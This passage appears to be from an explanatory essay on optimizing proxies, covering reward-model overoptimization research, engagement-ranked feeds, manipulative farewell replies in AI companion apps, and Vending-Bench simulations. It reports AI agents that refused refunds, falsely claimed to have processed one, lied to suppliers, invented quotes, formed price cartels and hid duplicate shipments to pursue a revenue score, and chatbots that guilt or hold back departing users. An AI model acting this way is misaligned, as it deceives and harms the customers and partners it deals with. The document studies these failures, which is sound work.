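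They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that it produces higher-scoring answers. To measure how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute their answers. It is zero for identical models and grows as the optimized model favors answers that the original would rarely have given. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

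$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the improvement reverses.

The gain in quality from best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when the system picks the best of about 147 answers, and is only 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, and the curve they had fitted on 1,000 or fewer predicted the result well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data would be.

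Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not make overoptimization worse. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Optimization pressure is therefore distinct from a model's general ability, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

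Developers commonly penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original version. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers for a given distance moved, although the researchers suspected that this finding depended on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to reward models' mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why quality fell rather than just rising more slowly than the score, because under such noise a higher score always means higher expected quality. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, however, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then keep lengthening answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

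Kwa and colleagues investigated whether heavy-tailed errors could explain the decline. They studied the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme scores and found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers couldn't search every possible text. Their preferred explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so the answers with the most inflated scores tend to be bad. The length example fits this, because a reward model that overrates length makes its biggest errors on answers that are far too long.

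The experiments by Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the true objective, so they measure only the gap between the labels and a model of those labels. They leave out the gap between the labels and what the labelers wanted, which is the part of the problem closest to semantic misalignment. People may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and Gao and colleagues name this second gap as the main limitation of their work. With human labels, the total gap could be larger than their curves suggest.

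### What later work has added

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the language model directly on the human comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the general pattern. Correcting for the length of answers didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length is evidently not the only flaw these methods can exploit.

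Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled a hole in the 2022 results, which had no clean formula for the amount of data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The formula comes from an idealized model in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of $N$ draws improves only as the square root of $\log N$. A divergence of $K$ lets a system do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the system is in effect choosing among more answers than the data cover.

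More data therefore helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality, far more than formulas in which the gain grows with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. But plain $\log M$ did nearly as well, and it did very slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The evidence that the gain grows slowly is therefore strong, but the evidence for the formula's square root is weaker.

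Developers can't fully rely on this, because the researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which nobody has in practice. The theory sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain how far quality falls when optimization continues. The test was also synthetic, with no human judges and no retraining of the language model.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar selection model to study much worse outcomes. According to Aouad and colleagues, an agent in that model that optimizes its objective over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. The reward-model experiments don't test anything comparable, since they all measure the quality of written answers.

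### When a proxy is safe enough

Optimization is safest when the proxy and the goal coincide. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound program checks the proof, no amount of optimization can produce a passing proof that is wrong. Few tasks are like this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues on when optimizing a proxy can never work against the true objective. Apart from trivial cases, this requires the proxy to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true objective does.

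An imperfect proxy can be good enough if the system stays close to behavior people have already checked. In a 2025 paper, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan give conditions under which a correlation between proxy and true reward, measured on a reference system, supports guarantees for new systems that stay near it. In the headline example, the correlation found between $a=1$ and $a=4$ would justify small steps beyond 4 but not a jump to 10.

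Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily small. It behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. Limiting KL divergence won't prevent this, but capping the reward would. A cap has a drawback when extremes matter, because a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

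Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two further ways to make an incomplete proxy safe. One is to have the machine hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. A writer who must keep accuracy at 8, for example, can raise attraction only by putting in extra effort, which benefits the reader. It is hard, though, to hold fixed an attribute that nobody thought to mention.

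The person can instead keep changing the proxy. At each step it should contain the attributes that matter most, those for which a given amount of resources adds the most utility. For the headline writer, that is attraction while $a$ is below 5 and accuracy once it is above 5. Each step must be small enough that the ranking doesn't change during it. The machine also mustn't be wasteful. If it might destroy a lot of accuracy for a trivial gain in clicks, the only way to guarantee no loss in the paper's model is to switch it off immediately. The method also requires the person to know how much each attribute matters at every step, and people often adopt a proxy because they can't measure that.

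*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single objective with a large collection of specific requirements. Each has its own measure of failure, set of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A system gets no credit for exceeding a threshold, which blocks the central trade in the headline example. If the requirements are at least 4 units of attraction and at least 4 of accuracy, the writer can choose any $a$ from 4 to 6, and the reader gets at least 4.45 out of a possible 4.47.

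A self-driving model that learns by imitating human drivers can improve its average score by predicting more accurately where people drift on a wide, empty road, while getting worse at rare hazards. If the model must also meet a separate requirement for handling hazards, better imitation on the empty road can't make up for collisions.

They then treat alignment as a generalization problem. Developers train the system on some of the requirements and test it on unseen ones drawn at random from the same source. If it passes, it has probably learned something broader than the criteria used in training.

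The paper includes a simple test with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose developers score failure from 0 to 1 and want to detect any system whose failure score exceeds 0.1 on more than 5% of the requirements. They draw 120 requirements at random, try the system on 35 fresh examples of each, and accept it only if its average failure is within the threshold for every sampled requirement. A system they want to detect has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test takes 4,200 examples, which is practical for many applications.

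The guarantee holds only for a system that developers finished before drawing the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements or a more complicated analysis. The test can also reject a good system, especially one right at a threshold. The 5% is the chance that a bad system passes, not the chance that a system that passed is bad.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't know in general how many requirements a system must train on before it will satisfy unseen ones, and their paper reports no experiments. Their guarantees also depend entirely on where the requirements come from. They suggest that an AI system could help write them, but note that it might share blind spots with the system under test. If nobody writes a requirement about accuracy, the random draw can never include one, and the writer who put all 10 units into attraction could pass all 120 tests.

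## Clicks against trust

In the headline example, clicks kept rising after readers had stopped benefiting. Those numbers were invented, but search engines, social networks and chatbot makers have run into similar divergences with real users. Researchers who studied them looked at whether people kept clicking on ads, wanted more of what an algorithm chose for them, or planned to quit. They mostly didn't ask whether people trusted a brand.

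### How a click comes back as training data

A ranking system chooses which posts or articles a person sees first. It uses records of what people clicked, watched and answered to predict what they will respond to next. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such a system puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top, where more people see them. Some of those people click, and the system then learns from their clicks.

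*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop in which users' behavior becomes training data for the algorithm, the algorithm determines what users see, and what they see changes their behavior. Small early differences can grow as the loop repeats. Suppose two equally good articles appear on a page that 1,000 people visit each day. Everyone notices the top article, only 40% notice the second, and a tenth of those who notice an article click on it. The top article gets 100 clicks a day and the other gets 40. If the system ranks by total clicks, the top article stays there and leads by 600 clicks after ten days, even though the two are equally good.

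Engineers can correct for an article's position, but the example resembles the result of a 2006 experiment that Lerman cites. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs dominated, and a song's success varied widely between groups that started from identical conditions. A song's quality, measured in a separate control group, predicted its popularity poorly.

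The loop also depends on which behavior gets recorded. Someone who sees a headline about a celebrity's "shocking" illness may click within a second. Ten minutes later she may decide the article wasted her time, and by next month she may avoid the site. The system records the click at once, but it records her judgment only if she acts on it.

Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are also easier to predict than considered judgments. They come sooner and more often, which gives a model more examples to learn from, and they vary less from person to person. People fall back on them when they face too much information, as in an endless feed. As a system gets better at predicting clicks, it may therefore mainly get better at triggering these reactions.

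Her paper offers a framework for research and reports no new experiment. She uses the framework to connect political polarization, teenagers' mental health and distorted popularity rankings, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental-health problems. Even if the loop operates as she describes, the harm it does depends on how far people's clicks differ from what they want, and it could do little harm if people were usually glad to have read what they clicked on.

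### Inferring what people want

Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from people's behavior, from *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) explains why this can fail even with unlimited data. It calls a task an inversion problem when the goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, that the behavioral data don't measure directly. The designer then has to infer the mental state from behavior, which requires some theory of how mental states produce behavior.

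Their example is a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he buys only small bags. The pantry detects that he finishes every bag and orders bigger ones. Its maker promised that it would learn what he prefers, but it has learned what he will eat.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn this conflict into a mathematical model. A user looks at items in a feed one at a time. Her reflective self gets an average value $v$ from each item while she remains interested, and each item costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she stays interested with probability $q$. But each item also has a probability $p$ of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one whether or not she wanted to stop. The researchers call $p$ the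 content's "moreishness". The expected length of a visit, in items, is

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and its expected net value to the reflective self is

$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items she sees while interested, and the second covers those she sees after she would rather have left. Her reflective self decides whether to visit, and she stays away if $S$ is negative.

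Take $W=1$, $v=1.3$ and $q=0.9$, and let the platform make its content gradually more moreish.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

Visits get longer at every step until she quits. A platform that judges its success by visit length would see steady improvement, then a sudden, unexplained departure. The platform could also have reached 13 items per visit by holding her interest for longer, with $q=12/13$ and $p=0$. Her net value would then be 3.9, but the average visit length would be the same.

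The platform in this model tries to make the user happy and treats a long visit as a sign that it has succeeded. More moreish content can also benefit the user, up to a point. If more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that $v=1.3+0.4p$, the user's net value rises from 3 to 4 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls, reaching zero at about $p=0.87$. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two kinds of content to salad and potato chips, and guests may be better off when a host keeps refilling the salad bowl.

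In the model, only the reflective self's preferences count as the user's real ones. Someone who values an evening of silly videos for its own sake could reject that value judgment.

An audit of Facebook suggests that users' automatic behavior can make a ranking diverge from what they say they want. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report that Facebook's main feed in the United States ranked posts by White users' Black friends lower than posts by their White friends, and vice versa. In India, the feed did the same to Hindu users' Muslim friends. The pattern persisted after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content, and users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, didn't show this bias.

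The feed and the friend tool differ in other ways, so that comparison alone can't establish the cause. But the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender, in which time pressure appeared to increase the bias.

### Worse search results, better numbers

Internet companies test changes by showing them to a random group of users and comparing that group with everyone else, a method called A/B testing. In one test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug caused very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

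Both figures rose because people who don't find an answer search again and click on more ads, which look better beside bad results. Bing's executives had set the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, and many project teams had incentives to raise them. A system that automatically kept whichever version scored higher on the two test figures would have kept the bug.

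Kohavi and colleagues trace the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. An A/B test fixes the number of users by design, so it can't show whether a change attracts or repels people overall. Satisfied users come back, so more sessions per user is a good sign. More queries per session is usually a bad sign because it often means people are struggling, although fewer queries can also mean they gave up.

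The total number of queries doesn't show this difference. Suppose an average user makes 10 visits a month and enters 2 queries per visit, for a total of 20. Poor results then raise the number of queries per visit to 2.5. Even if the user gets annoyed and cuts back to 9 visits, the total rises 12.5%, to 22.5.

The Bing case is strong evidence that a metric can improve when search results get worse, because users were randomly assigned and nobody doubts that the results were worse. It is weaker evidence about lost trust. Kohavi and colleagues argue that customers would eventually leave, as they would leave a shop that raised its prices, but they don't report measuring any departures. To fix the problem, they made sessions per user a key part of the measure Bing uses to judge experiments.

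### Learning to ignore ads

Google's search advertising team measured how users' responses to ads change over time. Users who see too many poor ads may stop looking at ads, which the team calls ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect, called ads sightedness.

These effects are hard to see in an ordinary A/B test. A group that gets more ads will probably click more because there are more ads to click on, and this immediate increase can hide a small decline in people's willingness to click. Seasonal changes and updates to the ad system can hide it too. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to deal with these problems.

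In the first method, Google shows two groups different ads for a long period, often about three months, and then shows both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking during this "post-period" must come from what the groups saw earlier. For example, if the group that had seen more ads now clicked on 2.9% of ads and the other group on 3.0%, the gap would measure how much the first group had learned to ignore ads.

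This method produces results only after the test ends, so the team added a second one. Each day, Google picks a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally sees the old ads, and shows them the new version for that day only. It compares them with browsers that have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same version that day, so any difference in their click rates again reflects past experience, and the team can track it as it develops.

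Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute these shifts to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages behind them. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The paper says this reduction was good for both users and the business, and that it is misguided in the long run to believe that more ads always mean more money.

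The method is better than a short test for studying eroded trust because it separates changes in people from changes in what they see. The business result is less certain, because it is the company's own account and the team's summary gives no revenue figures for the cut. The team also had few long-term studies to learn from, and its models had trouble with changes to the page design. But the experiments do show that people learn from disappointing clicks and later act on what they learned, which is how one would expect clickbait to damage a publication.

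### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with people's stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

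The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. They left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about those opponents. The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, since a company that wants people to return would presumably try to keep them in a good mood. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

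Even so, readers said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. The algorithm did worse than date order only for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. By readers' own judgment, the ranking barely improved on date order, but it didn't fill their feeds with tweets they disliked.

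These ratings are averages from a single moment, so they don't show the effects of months of angry tweets. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. Milli and colleagues cite a longer 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that measured people's overall hostility towards the other party. The ranking algorithms had no significant effect on that hostility between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. This is consistent with the Twitter ratings, since an unpleasant tweet can briefly sour someone's mood without changing their politics. Neither study measures what happens when writers learn what the algorithm favors and produce more of it for everyone.

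### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters to talk to. Many make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so longer conversations can earn them more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. In some of these sets, more than half of the longest conversations did, so the most engaged users are the most likely to say they are leaving.

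The researchers then tested six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot before the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Five of the apps replied manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The manipulative replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints of something left to say, and role-played attempts to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

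De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table covers a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative message.

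| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds before leaving | Average further messages | Negative reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | not coded |
| Hint of something left to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 4.1% |
| Role-played grab of the arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 32.6% |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55.1 | 1.46 | 10.9% |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 6.4% |
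| Plea not to leave | 41.7 | 0.93 | 20.8% |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, though the average message counts in their table give a ratio closer to 16. Time spent rose at most about sixfold.

Curiosity explained the extra engagement when the chatbot hinted at something more to say, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. About 75% of the sampled people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and a message count would include even an irritated "I'm leaving now" as engagement. Many answered politely, apparently because it felt rude not to.

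In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticize it to others, and more likely to feel that it was manipulating them and might be legally liable. Coercive or needy messages had the worst effects. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring damage to a brand. But it measured what people said they would do about an app in an experiment, and users attached to a companion may behave differently.

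The reply that held people longest also drew the fewest negative reactions. A company that maximized engagement and relied on complaints to catch problems would tend to drop the reply about grabbing the user's arm and keep the hint. The audit shows that an engagement metric would reward these replies, but not whether the five companies chose the tactics, trained chatbots on engagement until the tactics emerged, or built characters that talk like clingy people in fiction.

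### From clicks to trust in a publication

None of these four studies measured trust in a news outlet, so they support only by analogy the claim that clickbait makes readers lose trust in a publication. The Google experiments are the best analogy, because an ad that leads to a poor page resembles a headline that leads to a disappointing article. In both cases, people could learn to expect less and click less.

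The analogy could fail in a few ways. A reader who finds an article through social media may not notice who published it, or may blame the social network. Readers of a gossip site may know that its headlines exaggerate and enjoy them anyway, so they have no trust to lose. Readers may trust a familiar newspaper because they have read it for years, in which case a few teasing headlines would hardly affect that trust.

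The last possibility makes a short experiment hard to interpret. If people read five clickbait headlines in one sitting and then rate the outlet no lower, clickbait may be harmless, or five headlines may be too few. A design like Google's would help. A publisher could randomly assign subscribers to see either teasing or plain headlines on the same articles for several months, then give everyone plain headlines. If the group that had seen teasing headlines now clicked less or rated the outlet as less trustworthy, the earlier headlines would be the likely reason. If the groups didn't differ, that null result would be much more informative than one from a single sitting.

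### The case for counting clicks

Companies have good reasons to rely on behavior. Almost every visit produces behavioral data, while survey answers are rare on real platforms, as Milli and colleagues point out. A system that has to rank a post minutes after it appears can't wait for readers to reflect on it.

Behavior is also harder to fake than an opinion. Anyone can say they want more documentaries about the Roman Senate, but watching one takes an hour. Measuring behavior therefore protects a platform against users who exaggerate their good taste, but not against publishers, who can get genuine clicks with a misleading headline.

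Stated preferences have biases of their own. From the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because this selection removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same.

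The Facebook audit had found the reverse, with stated preferences increasing people's exposure to friends of another race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side deliberately, not only in quick reactions. If so, asking them to think harder won't remove the bias. Their results may also reflect the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing one-sidedness, so stated preferences can be useful with some adjustment.

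The better defense of behavioral data is that companies can choose which behavior to count. Bing's sessions per user and Google's measure of users' long-run willingness to click are also behavioral, but they are harder to raise by annoying people. Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests this is because the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to make one. Return visits therefore provide evidence of considered preferences that the length of a visit doesn't.

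Return visits are a late signal, though. In the earlier table, the user keeps coming back while the value of her visits falls from 3 to 0, and she leaves only when it would become negative. Real users differ in what else they could be doing, so some would leave earlier, and a platform with millions of users would see return visits decline gradually. It might still wait months for a clear signal unless it can estimate the long-run effect sooner. And if people return to a companion app because they feel guilty about leaving it alone, their visits would overstate how much they want to be there.

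## Revenue against customer goodwill

A shop, like a platform, can learn too late that it has annoyed people if it waits for return visits to fall. *Goodwill* is customers' readiness to return, recommend a business and forgive its mistakes, so it earns money only after the present sale. A system that maximizes revenue has a reason to protect goodwill if later sales count towards its objective and customers react to bad treatment. In 2026, several AI agents that ran simulated businesses refused refunds and lied to suppliers. Their conduct is good evidence of how agents pursue a revenue target, but much weaker evidence of how much goodwill a business would lose as a result, because the simulated customers may not react to bad treatment at all.

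### The arithmetic of a refund

A vending machine sells a customer a stale snack, and she asks for her $3.50 back. Refusing saves the owner $3.50. Suppose that paying raises the chance of her returning by 0.5, and that a returning customer brings in $1 of profit a week. Paying then gains 50 cents a week on average, so over $T$ weeks its net value in dollars is

$$0.5T-3.50,$$

which is positive only if $T$ is more than 7.

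Now suppose the owner tells an AI agent to maximize profit over a 52-week year.

| Week of the complaint | Weeks left | Expected profit from paying | Net value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | $25.50 | $22.00 |
| 26 | 26 | $13.00 | $9.50 |
| 45 | 7 | $3.50 | $0 |
| 50 | 2 | $1.00 | −$2.50 |

An agent that follows this objective perfectly pays every such refund before week 45 and none after it. The owner will still have the machine the following year, so she would want the agent to pay in week 50 too. A five-year objective would only postpone the problem, because the agent would start refusing refunds seven weeks before the end of the fifth year.

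The length of this final stretch depends on the size of the refund relative to the sales it protects. If the customer wanted $35 back and everything else stayed the same, the refund would take 70 weeks to break even, and an agent with a one-year objective would refuse it from the first day.

A refund isn't always profitable, even over an unlimited horizon, because regular customers move away or find another machine. If a returning customer has a 90% chance of coming back each following week, paying the refund brings an expected profit of $5(1-0.9^T)$ dollars over $T$ weeks, which takes 12 weeks to exceed $3.50. If the chance is 80%, the expected profit never exceeds $2.50. An owner who cared only about profit would then refuse however far ahead she looked, even though she may owe the customer the money because the snack was stale.

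Real shops also have less information than this example assumes. A shop knows exactly what a refund costs but has to estimate how it changes the customer's behavior. An agent that counts only what appears in the accounts will record the refund as a $3.50 loss with no gain.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, tests AI agents in a business much like this one. It gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one year. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, places orders by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the simulation ends early. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

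The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximize that balance and specify that "unrealized potential profits do not count". Goodwill left over at the end of the year is a potential profit of this kind, so it doesn't count toward the score.

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, the agents know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine.

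Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, since Arena agents compete for the same customers. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, presents an average of $11,182 as the result of competition between agents, but Claude Opus 5 earned that amount when it ran the machine alone.

### Refunds, lies and cartels

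Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged $8,017.59 when run alone. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the previous record, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was $5,478.16. Opus 4.6 achieved this partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Inc. reports that in one such case, the agent offered a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered.

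Claude World quotes the agent's review of its year, which lists "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credits it with saving hundreds of dollars. The agent also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was buying from competitors too. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In the Arena, the agent recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

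Claude Opus 4.7 behaved similarly in the Arena and lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both agents received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid them all and still made more money. Opus 4.7 also invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real ones. GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels, but in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the company behind the test, calls it "basically clean". The article attributes GPT-5.5's win to lower prices.

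Results for the next Claude model seemed to confirm that honesty reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled *Better Alignment, Worse Performance*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception of earlier models and engaged in less price fixing. But it earned much less than previous Opus and Sonnet models when operating alone, and in the Arena it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

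Most of its losses had little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, possibly because long reasoning filled its working memory and forced it to summarize and discard earlier information more often.

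Negotiation is the one area where honesty may have mattered. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Invented quotes could explain some of that difference, but so could persistence, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Claude Fable 5 was less honest than Opus 4.8 but did not perform better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. In five Arena runs, it was the only agent to start a price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 finished behind both. When it ran a vending machine alone, it earned less than Opus 4.7 however much reasoning it used.

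In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same tendency to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but its rate of collusion per email was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

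Claude Opus 5 competed in the Arena in July 2026 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computation because there was no clear penalty.

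Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These broken truces are poor evidence of harm to customers. When agents agreed to stop undercutting one another, customers paid more until one of the agents broke the truce. Opus 4.8, for example, raised its main drink prices by about 34% after one agreement with its rivals.

The newest results break the pattern in which the winner behaved best. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026) found no collusion among the three models, but all of them deceived suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four Arena games, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments so that it could keep goods a supplier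 had sent twice by mistake.

### Whether bad conduct paid

The balances don't strongly support the claim that ruthless agents earn more or the claim that honest agents do, though people have drawn both lessons from these results.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
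| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

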